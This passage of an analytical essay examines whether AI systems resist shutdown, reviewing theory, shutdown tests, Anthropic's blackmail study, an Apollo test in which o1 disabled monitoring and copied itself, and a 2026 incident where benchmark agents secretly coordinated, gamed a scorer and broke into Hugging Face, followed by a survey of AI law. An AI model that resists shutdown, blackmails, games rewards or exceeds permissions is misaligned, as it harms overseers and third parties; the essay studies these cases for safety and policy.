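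Turner and Tadepalli also note that a trained model may not have reward as its goal. Reward adjusts the model's parameters during training, but it doesn't necessarily determine what the model will do in new situations. Developers also don't choose rewards at random, so what is true of most possible reward functions may not be true of the ones they use. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

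### Whether survival is worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow objects to the convergence thesis on the grounds that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. He points out that a billion dollars might help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because it would take too much of his time and he might well fail. In the earlier example, a system would gain 20 by being safe from shutdown, but it would have no reason to resist if resisting meant losing 25.

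Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that we shouldn't think it more likely than not to make choices that promote its own survival. The same goes for acquiring resources and enhancing its own intelligence. For example, if it only wants to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

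He does find that Sia would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires and give her more choices later. He stresses that a preference for more choices later isn't the same as a preference for survival, though the two may favour the same option in particular decisions. In his view, these tendencies at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

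Gallow seems to disagree with Turner and colleagues partly because they count outcomes differently. Turner and colleagues typically model shutdown as a single final state, while staying on can lead to many. In Gallow's account, Sia's desires concern the whole course of the world, which could continue in countless ways after somebody switched Sia off.

Some people reply to Gallow that resisting would have little downside for a superintelligence. He answers that a downside is just something an agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes knowledge of Sia's desires. His answer seems too quick, because the time an attempt takes and the risk that it fails depend partly on skill. A more capable system would often need less time and be less likely to fail, whatever it wanted.

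A better reply is that companies train systems to finish tasks rather than giving them random desires, and a system can't finish most tasks once it is off. Gallow acknowledges that training might give a system a desire to do its task, but sets the point aside. However, if training determines a system's goals, it can also teach the system to stop when somebody asks, so self-preservation would no longer be a general truth about intelligent agents.

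A related dispute is whether a rational agent would protect its goals from change, which matters when people want to retrain a system and not just switch it off. Gallow finds that it would have some tendency to do so. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues that rationality doesn't require this, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so can't be failing to take the means to a goal it has. The paper may be right about rationality, but a system could still protect its goals because of how developers trained it.

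### Behaviour that training rewards

A system could learn to resist shutdown without weighing costs and benefits. Suppose developers train an agent on long tasks, and one attempt in five is interrupted. The agent scores 80 on average if it never blocks the interruptions and 95 if it happens to find a way to block them. Training strengthens behaviour that leads to higher scores, so that 15-point difference can produce an agent that resists out of habit.

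An agent can learn to avoid interruptions without understanding what shutdown is, but only if interruptions occur during training, the agent stumbles on a way around them, and the scoring doesn't detect the workaround. The habit must also persist once people use the agent for real work.

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, describes two ways in which training can produce goals that developers didn't intend. In specification gaming, a system satisfies the literal instruction but defeats its purpose. OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. The agent went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but departs from it later. For example,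 if keeping a process running always went together with finishing a job in training, an agent might learn to keep the process running when its developers meant it to finish the job.

In a 2023 review, Hadshar found strong evidence of specification gaming, but few examples of goal misgeneralisation, and those were open to interpretation. She knew of no public example of an AI system seeking power for a misaligned goal. The review doesn't cover later systems.

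Language models might also learn self-preservation by imitating the people who wrote their training text, most of whom wanted to stay alive. Russell told the Senate that a model trained this way could absorb human-like goals, and that a conversation could then activate one of them. His example was Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told the journalist Kevin Roose at length that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Hadshar cites early experiments in which larger models, and models with more training on human feedback, were more likely to express a desire to avoid shutdown. Such statements are weak evidence of a goal, since a model can write a convincing plea for its life by imitation, whether or not it has that goal. They would matter more if the model were an agent that could act on them.

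How developers should deal with resistance depends on whether it comes from habit or calculation. They could probably train a habit away by interrupting agents often and rewarding them for stopping. A habit should also appear in trivial tasks, where resistance gains nothing, so tests have a fair chance of catching it. A system that resists only when it has a lot to gain could pass the same tests.

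### What resistance would require

According to Mint, Russell described a scenario at the 2026 Hindustan Times Leadership Summit in which AI systems shut down air traffic control in the United States for several weeks, until the government and the public lost patience and tried to take the systems offline. The systems might then try to preserve themselves by taking over the internet, in effect holding society to ransom, because people could stop them only by shutting the internet down. He thought this would cost tens of trillions of dollars and perhaps kill thousands or even millions of people as supply chains collapsed.

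Russell said that AI systems would do this if they could. To do it, they would have to see the shutdown coming, break into networks run by many separate organisations, and keep control while engineers everywhere tried to remove them. They would also need enough computing power beyond the reach of the companies being shut down. They wouldn't need bodies, since, as Russell told the Senate, AI systems can already send email, buy services and hire people. But taking over small, weakly defended networks, as models did in the British tests, is much easier than what they would have to do here. Russell doesn't expect such limits to last, as he now thinks AI will match human abilities within one to four years.

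The ransom works because people would switch the systems off only if they expected to lose less by doing so than by leaving them on. A system could therefore protect itself by increasing the losses from shutdown, even if it couldn't disable the switch. It may not need to take over the internet to do this, since people's dependence on the systems could be enough to make the losses too great, as in Critch and Russell's story of the production web.

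## What tests and incidents show about self-preservation

Nothing on the scale of Russell's scenario has happened. But models in tests have sabotaged scripts that would have shut them down, and in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while looking for a way to cheat on a benchmark. Some people cite these events as proof that the third tier has arrived, while others use them to argue that it is still speculative. They can reach opposite conclusions because "self-preservation" covers three separate claims: that AI systems resist shutdown, that they act against their instructions, and that they do either of these things to survive.

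There is strong evidence that systems act against instructions, now including a break-in at a real company. The evidence on shutdown comes from tests, and the results change greatly with the wording of the prompt. Evidence that any system acts to survive is thin, and the best of it comes from one variation of one experiment.

### Scheming and blackmail

An early test from December 2024 attracted wide attention. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (covertly pursuing aims that people did not intend), gave OpenAI's o1 model a goal and information indicating that acting on that goal would lead to shutdown. The model tried to deactivate the mechanism monitoring it in 5 per cent of cases, Futurism reported. When given information that a more obedient model might replace it, o1 tried to copy itself elsewhere in 2 per cent of cases. These rates are low, the model is now old, and the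 testers supplied both the goal and the threat. Still, the test showed that such behaviour was possible, which some people had doubted.

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment. It placed 16 models, including its own and models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, in the email system of a fictional company. In the best-known case, which the philosopher David Thorstad describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Claude could infer from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that most of the 16 models turned to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar when the researchers deliberately removed milder options.

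A model with an assigned goal can resort to blackmail to achieve it. Anthropic therefore also ran a version in which the model had no assigned goal and its replacement would have the same priorities but perform better. Most models still blackmailed the executive. This is the best laboratory evidence that self-preservation can be more than a means to a task, but it is ambiguous. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others wrote that they had served the company well, so their removal must be bad for it, or that the affair made the executive's assurances untrustworthy. Anthropic could not tell how much each of these reasons contributed and suspected a combination.

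Researchers at AISI objected in 2025 to how the field drew conclusions from such material. They compared research on scheming to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when scientists read human traits into their animals and relied too much on striking anecdotes. They also thought both fields lacked a strong theory to guide the research. The comparison is a fair warning about the blackmail transcripts, which are dramatic because the researchers who designed the test wrote a dramatic scenario. The blackmail rates still matter, because a model that blackmails people even in a badly designed scenario has done something its developer tried to train out of it.

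A more recent test shows how a prompt can lead a model to a particular answer. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) gives a model a scenario and two choices, then asks for its "superficial thoughts", which users will see, and its "true inner thoughts that will not be known by anyone". A model with no hidden opinion would have to invent one to follow this format. A second model judges whether the final decision came from a self-preservation instinct, and must ignore any self-preserving thoughts that came before the decision. That rule is sensible, because a passing thought is not a decision, but it doesn't correct for a prompt that assumes the model's private thoughts differ from those it shows users.

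### The shutdown tests

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, designed a test of whether models resist being shut down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model had to solve simple maths problems, running a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would start a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

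The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. As Thorstad points out, this is not very surprising. The prompt contained an instruction to complete the problems and nothing to indicate that the shutdown was anything other than an interruption.

Adding an instruction to comply cut resistance to zero for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4, which needed much blunter wording. Unexpectedly, models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where a company would naturally put a general rule about shutdown, than when it was in the user's message.

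In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, rebuilt the test and read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as it worked. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports the team's results, with 1,000 attempts for each version of the prompt.

| What the prompt said about shutdown | Grok 4 resisted (Schlatter and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro did not comply at once (Google DeepMind) |
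|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Between 88% and 95% | 93% |
| Comply with a shutdown | 72% | 16% |
| Comply even if it interferes with the task | 67% | No figure |
| Shutdown has priority over everything else | 2% | 0% |
| Shutdown has priority, and a newer model will replace you | No figure | 0% |

The columns measure different things. Google DeepMind counted everything except immediate compliance as a failure, so its 93 per cent figure includes attempts to hand in answers early or save work, which most people would not call resistance. Some attempts in the second version were more serious, with the model trying to disable or rename the shutdown script.

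Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the warning, it had written that it needed to finish the maths task or at least avoid losing its progress. In 89 per cent of the failures in the second version, it also raised the possibility that getting around the shutdown message was the real challenge. Google DeepMind then clarified in the prompt that shutdown took priority and that complying meant continuing to request problems. It added the second point because the model had sometimes stopped doing anything at all, treating inaction as the way to shut down.

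With both changes, Gemini complied every time, even when the prompt added that a newer model would replace it and that its own copy would be wiped. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 attempts with each prompt. A separate control used the original, unclear instructions, but the request to shut down came only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time.

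That control is the most informative part of the work. Finishing the maths removes a system's reason to resist if its only goal was to finish, but leaves that reason unchanged if its goal is to survive.

According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Palisade found that models resisted shutdown more when told they would never be run again, and called this survival behaviour. Google DeepMind saw no such effect. Both findings could be correct, because Google DeepMind added this warning only to a prompt whose instructions were already clear. The warning may matter only when the instructions leave the model some room to decide.

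Zero failures in 1,000 attempts also does not rule out rare failures. By a standard calculation, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 30 resisting agents among 10,000. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a larger sample might contain failures, and that its wording might not work in a modified version of the test. It concludes that the test has too many confounding factors to show whether models have a mild preference for survival.

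### Whether a clear instruction is enough

Readers argued about the results in the comments on Google DeepMind's post. One thought "ambiguity" was the wrong diagnosis. In this reader's view, the models had inferred that staying on would help with the task, but for now they gave explicit instructions more weight than that inference. A developer can forbid one such behaviour in a prompt, but nobody can list in advance the many others that would also help with a task. The reader expected the reasoning behind such behaviours to get stronger as companies train models on longer tasks.

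Another commenter answered that the models were pursuing only the task they had been given. On this view, a model may resist shutdown if staying on helps it finish the task, and an instruction that takes priority over the task will stop it from resisting. The commenter was more afraid of a model that carries its own goal from one session to the next, because no prompt would reliably override that goal, though the experiment gave no evidence of one.

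The first reader accepted the distinction but did not think it helped much, because a model that finds in every session that staying on is useful, whatever its task, would behave much like a model with a permanent wish to survive. This seems right about behaviour, but the remedies differ. A developer can deal with the first kind of model by controlling what it is asked to do and stating what takes priority, provided the model obeys.

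Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will. He denies that this supports the claim that they will resist when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe. The tests involved no serious harm and used a single task, and after models were plainly told not to resist, most of the remaining resistance came from one model, Grok 4. He adds that Google DeepMind removed the resistance with better instructions. His caution about the catastrophic case is justified, since a catastrophe would set back many goals and a system that gave any weight to human welfare would have a reason to stop. But the problem is not limited to Grok 4, since two other leading models resisted just as often before they were told not to.

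### Other evidence from 2026

Anyone able to retrain a model, including its developer, can make it defend its own existence. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers fine-tuned, or trained further on chosen examples, to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. In one training example, the answer to "Are you alive?" is that the model is not alive biologically, but that a shutdown would destroy things such as accumulated context and unfinished work.

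The researchers tested the trained model in 36 scenarios. In each, an AI auditor talked to the model for up to eight turns, and a separate judge scored the transcript for self-preservation from 1 to 10. The effect was strongest after training on answers in which the model spoke of its own stake in continuing. A milder set recommended continuation only because stopping would cause operational losses.

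In one conversation that scored 8, the model argued openly for being kept but did not refuse or deceive. A high score on such a scale can therefore describe a model that argues against being switched off and then allows it, which is a much smaller problem than sabotage. The experiment fits the simplest way Bengio describes for a self-preserving system to arise, which is that someone wants one. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces the same result.

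A study from the University of California found that models also act to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers called this peer preservation, and it increased when a model knew that other models were present in the scenario, according to Fortune (2026). They suggested that models may be copying the human habit of protecting loved ones and even strangers, or may have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". Neither explanation requires a model to care about itself, so even clear and repeated resistance to shutdown is weak evidence of self-interest.

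*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to grade this literature. It examines 19 studies of eight properties that a system might need to escape control, including self-preservation, strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would carry over to real use. A study that clearly failed on any of these counted as speculative.

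Self-preservation received a grade of "weakly plausible", which measures the quality of the evidence rather than the likelihood of the danger. Strategic deception received the same grade, based on a broader set of studies. Autonomous replication was graded only "speculative" because the two available studies reached opposite conclusions. No study scored high on whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory.

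The modest grade is more credible because the selection of studies favored positive results. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and striking positive results attract more attention than null ones. They also point out that a convincing test of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly, because it would give a system a real chance to escape. Their evidence covers only systems available by mid-2025. A year later, agents escaped from a test, although nobody had planned it as an experiment.

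### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden data. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, because the specified weakness doesn't lead to the data.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and read about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with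 the help of AI. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had switched off the public model's filters against hacking for the test.

The agents did not need the attack even to cheat. Within about four hours they had a method of producing the right answer to any task, as Cotra explained in an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*. But they had also read the paper that describes the benchmark, and they concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around the check they expected, and they broke into Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how it worked.

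The investigators had AI agents label the apparent motives of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Most attackers had several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
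| To carry out work that another agent had assigned | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns of misalignment: cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that look impossible, unauthorised communication, and the adoption of goals from other agents. It does not mention survival among the causes. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

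The incident does show that agents can act against instructions. They were told in the prompt to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of the task. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time quickly joined in. One declined because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real person because it considered this social engineering, but Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts very rarely changed what agents did. They found no agent that tried to alert a human.

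This makes the shutdown tests less reassuring. In those tests a clear instruction was enough, because a model could obey it and still count as having done what the user wanted. The ExploitGym instruction was also clear, but an agent with an impossible task could obey it only by failing. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up and that their training had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating.

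Other disclosures from 2026 also suggest that models do not always follow instructions. Anthropic revealed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8 per cent). But a count of such actions does not distinguish an agent that exceeds its permissions in order to finish a task from one that does so to keep itself running.

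### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the agents at OpenAI did roughly the opposite of preserving themselves. An agent could learn how the scorer behaved only by submitting its task, which ended its run. Several agents therefore set up experiments that would send information to other agents after they had stopped. Others tried to bring down the program they were supposed to attack, in case an easier version replaced it, though they could no longer complete their task if none did. One message authorised such an experiment only if the agent accepted "permadeath".

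It is disputed whether these were real sacrifices, a question Cotra and her interviewer discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Many of the agents thought the scorer would fail them anyway because they had already seen an answer obtained by cheating. One of them, which still had a very large budget of computing time, hesitated, came under pressure from other agents, and then reasoned that its own prospects were probably close to nil and that sacrifice was rational. By contrast, the agent that had first proposed the experiments withdrew from one near the end of its own run. It estimated the risk to its task at more than 10 per cent and thought the information would add little.

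These decisions fit the instrumental account of self-preservation fairly well. The agents protected their runs while they could still pass, and some gave them up when passing seemed out of reach. If agents wanted to survive for its own sake, we would expect those with plenty of time left to be more reluctant to give up their runs, whatever their prospects. Some agents also acted to help others, giving up time or taking risks with no benefit to their own task.

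It is less clear what an agent would be preserving. Ending a run does not delete the model, which can be started again thousands of times, so giving up a run is not like dying. One agent that was running out of budget passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task, and the newer agent continued the project. If AI systems come to protect something, it may be a shared project rather than a single run, and a test that threatens one copy with shutdown could miss this.

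The incident also did not properly test whether the agents would resist shutdown. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process killed them without warning, which would have given them no chance to resist. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents a day later, some of them waited for access to return, apparently taking the lockout for a technical fault.

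The finding that the agents had no survival motive has limits. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and they warn that it made mistakes, tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and had taken part in the attack. They had no time to check the table of motives in detail. They also looked only at what agents wrote and did, so a tendency that training had instilled without any written reasoning would be harder to find. Still, an agent that wrote freely about stolen credentials and fooling the scorer had little reason to hide a wish to survive.

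### Three readings of the same events

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) attributes most of the behaviour to how companies train their models, first to imitate human text and then to earn rewards. After training, the models act as if rewards were still coming. Agents whose goals overlap will cooperate because it benefits them.

He cautiously writes that self-preservation may explain some behaviours, such as those of an AI that finds out a new version will replace it. The laboratory tests used this situation. He also says that words such as "seek" and "try" are shorthand for a mechanism and do not imply consciousness. On this view, it matters little whether an agent truly wants to survive if treating it as a goal-seeker predicts what it will do.

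Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency, went further in a series of lectures in November 2026, arguing that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. He said the main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take complete control.

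The transcripts support his account of what was missing. Agents often reasoned about getting past automatic checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they reasoned about avoiding detection by people. His comparison is useful because it is specific enough to check against later incidents. But the missing elements are a large part of what defines a takeover. A burglar with no interest in the government is not most of the way to a coup, even if a coup would also involve breaking into buildings. One possible reply is that an AI system could acquire the missing elements without much change, because people who try to stop it are obstacles to whatever it is doing.

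An essay in Breakthrough Journal finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Its two writers say they have no special knowledge of AI and that their experience is in debates about environmental risk. By their account, the agents learned their tactics in training, which rewarded cheating that went unnoticed. They attribute the rest of the behavior to impossible tasks, huge computing budgets and a poorly secured test environment. They also say that every prominent incident has involved models in situations designed to test their limits, and they see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

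That is correct about the setting of the Hugging Face attack, although the victim was real and one of the models was already on public sale, without its usual filters. They also complain that people call a model misaligned both when it follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and when it breaks an instruction not to hack a website. The word is confusing unless the speaker says whose intentions the model departed from.

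Like Bengio and Christiano, the essay attributes the behaviour to training that rewards success, including success by cheating. They disagree about what this implies for more capable systems. The essay argues that careful containment and ordinary safeguards should deal with most of the problem. Bengio thinks the behaviour could become more severe as capabilities grow unless companies change how they train the most advanced models. Christiano thinks none of the available fixes is yet reliable, partly because models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Even if the evidence shows that these systems lack volition, that does not settle the disagreement, because an agent can do the same damage out of a trained habit.

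Google DeepMind's control would be a good test for the internal model that led the attack. If that model resisted a shutdown request after finishing its task, it would have no task left to protect, and survival would be a much better explanation for the resistance. Outsiders cannot currently run the test. OpenAI has quarantined the model's weights. Wijk and colleagues could not query the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either.

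## Which risks laws and company safety policies cover

A company such as OpenAI can decide whether to run a test like that unless a law requires it. To turn a risk into a legal duty, legislators have to define the risk, set a threshold above which it counts, require someone to assess or report it, and attach a penalty. If any of these is missing, a company can write about the risk at length without having a legal duty to act on it. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has all four parts.

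### What counts as catastrophic in California

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers harm from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm counts only if a frontier model materially contributes to it in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

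SB 53 requires both certain kinds of conduct and a certain scale of harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* could suggest that any one element is enough, because it lists the casualty threshold and the three kinds of conduct as four separate items. An earlier draft of the law seems to have set a more lenient threshold, since a California State Assembly committee analysis puts it at 100 people.

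The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that sets their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Reporting on internal models matters because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had never released. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, so bad publicity probably deters more than the fine.

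Much of the misuse that people already suffer falls below this threshold. Americans reported $893 million in AI-linked fraud to the FBI in 2025, which would be too little even if it had all been one incident. In cybersecurity, SB 53 mainly covers AI that acts alone, and leaves hackers who supervise their AI agents to ordinary criminal law. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 would therefore have trouble qualifying, whatever damage it did, because people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

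The clause on evading control doesn't mention survival or any other goal, so it could cover agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. But it isn't clear that OpenAI would have had to report that attack under SB 53. The law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three require an injury, a death or catastrophic harm. The fourth is when a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking rather than elicit deception, which helps the case for reporting. But the agents were mostly trying to fool a scorer, and a lawyer could argue that a scorer is not a safety control.

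Another analysis from the California State Assembly records amendments that limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. This reduces trivial reports, but the state may also receive fewer reports of near misses, which are its best warning of a loss of control.

SB 53 has no category for seizure of power. If a president ordered military robots to fire on protesters, and they killed hundreds, the robots would be obeying their user under human supervision, so the law would probably not cover the event. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A coup is not lawful, but a leader who removes checks on his power one by one may have a legal argument for each step. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer, so a future Pentagon contract could override some of the duties it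 imposes.

SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, which could help against a company head who seeks power for himself. If an employee accuses an officer or director, the company may not have to show that person the complaint. But the law protects only staff who handle critical safety incidents, and they must reasonably believe that there is a specific danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. An engineer who noticed that a model favoured the chief executive would need reason to believe that this broke the law or could lead to a catastrophe, such as the deaths of 50 people.

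### Other American rules

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill used a narrower test than California's SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

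SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that private bodies certify AI models as safe. In its original form, it gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. Certifiers might catch problems that a fixed legal definition misses, but only if they look for them, and certifiers paid by developers have little reason to ask whether a developer has become too powerful.

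The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. A company that ignores it faces no legal penalty, so the accord lacks the last of the four parts, whatever risks it covers.

### What the European Union bans

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, imposes duties on others that it classes as high-risk, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Several of the bans concern misuse. One covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. According to RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices*, the distortion can be either the objective or the effect, so a regulator need not prove intent. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerable people, and the German regulator's guide, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, gives the example of AI that targets older people with scams. Fraud far below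 California's threshold can therefore be illegal under the AI Act. The Act also applies to whoever sells the system, which matters because people who already ignore fraud law are unlikely to obey the ban.

A further ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It prohibits AI systems that produce sexual or intimate content without consent and those that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, unless that person has given consent that is "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", as quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). It applies even if there is only one victim.

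Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the ban also covers some systems that were not designed for the purpose. This matters because the group Senator Blumenthal described in 2023 had adapted a general image generator. However, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, altering an existing picture is not "manipulation" if it neither exposes more of the body nor changes the nature of the sexual activity.

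Fines go up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement, and people can complain to them or go to court. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the first day, the Commission also used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading. That was a good place to start because the makers of these apps may be harder to find than the main app stores.

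On the same day, a grace period ended for older systems that generate text, images, audio or video. Jarovsky notes that their providers must now mark the output as artificial in machine-readable form or risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. This should help platforms recognise disinformation from careless users, but it will do less to stop a propagandist who runs an open-weight model and removes the marking.

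Other bans come closer to addressing second-tier risks. The Act forbids social scoring, predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime, and the untargeted collection of face images to build recognition databases. It also restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats. These rules apply to governments and limit tools they could use to find and punish opponents, but they do not cover military or national security uses. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) counts the exclusion of purely military systems among the main gaps in the law. A leader who commands AI-run security forces could avoid much of the Act by classing them as a matter of national security.

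The high-risk class mostly covers dangers that the three tiers leave out. It includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, such as the biased loan algorithm that fits no tier, as well as systems that screen job applicants or are meant to influence how people vote. Their providers will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed most of these duties to December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, Orrick gives the date as 2 August 2028. The amendments have been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

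### Four named risks for general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models are closer to SB 53. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the detailed rules assumed that the rules would affect 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that there could be hundreds of models with systemic risk within a few years.

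Those detailed rules are in a Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, and following it does not prove that a company has obeyed the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. A company that signs the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, it must set measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describe the safeguards it would need at each level. The Code calls these levels "systemic risk tiers", but they measure how serious a single risk has become and are unrelated to the three tiers of public debate.

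The Code mentions concentration of power elsewhere, in a long list of examples that also includes the environment, privacy and non-human welfare. A company must draw on this list when it looks for further risks, but it can drop an item at several points. It may decide that concentration of power does not stem from its model, or that the risk is not systemic because it is not specific to the most advanced capabilities. Google's ownership of about a quarter of the world's AI compute would be easy to dismiss on the second ground, since that power comes from chips. Even if the company accepts the risk as systemic, it may conclude that measurable levels are unsuitable for it and use another test, which the Code does not allow for the four named risks.

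Academic work had already identified concentration of power as a systemic risk. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 papers and found 13 categories of systemic risk, including the concentration of military, economic or political power in the hands of those who control AI. The drafters therefore had the category available, but the review did not assess how plausible any of the risks were, so it cannot show that concentration of power belonged among the four.

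Two less prominent provisions in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) would help a little against a company head who wanted power. Companies must protect their models against insiders, and the glossary lists senior management as an example of insiders. Companies must also tell the AI Office how a model is meant to rank instructions, so an official could spot a model designed to put the chief executive's orders above the law. But a secret loyalty would not appear in that description, and measures against theft do little about an executive who already has authorised access and tells the staff, or an AI, what to build.

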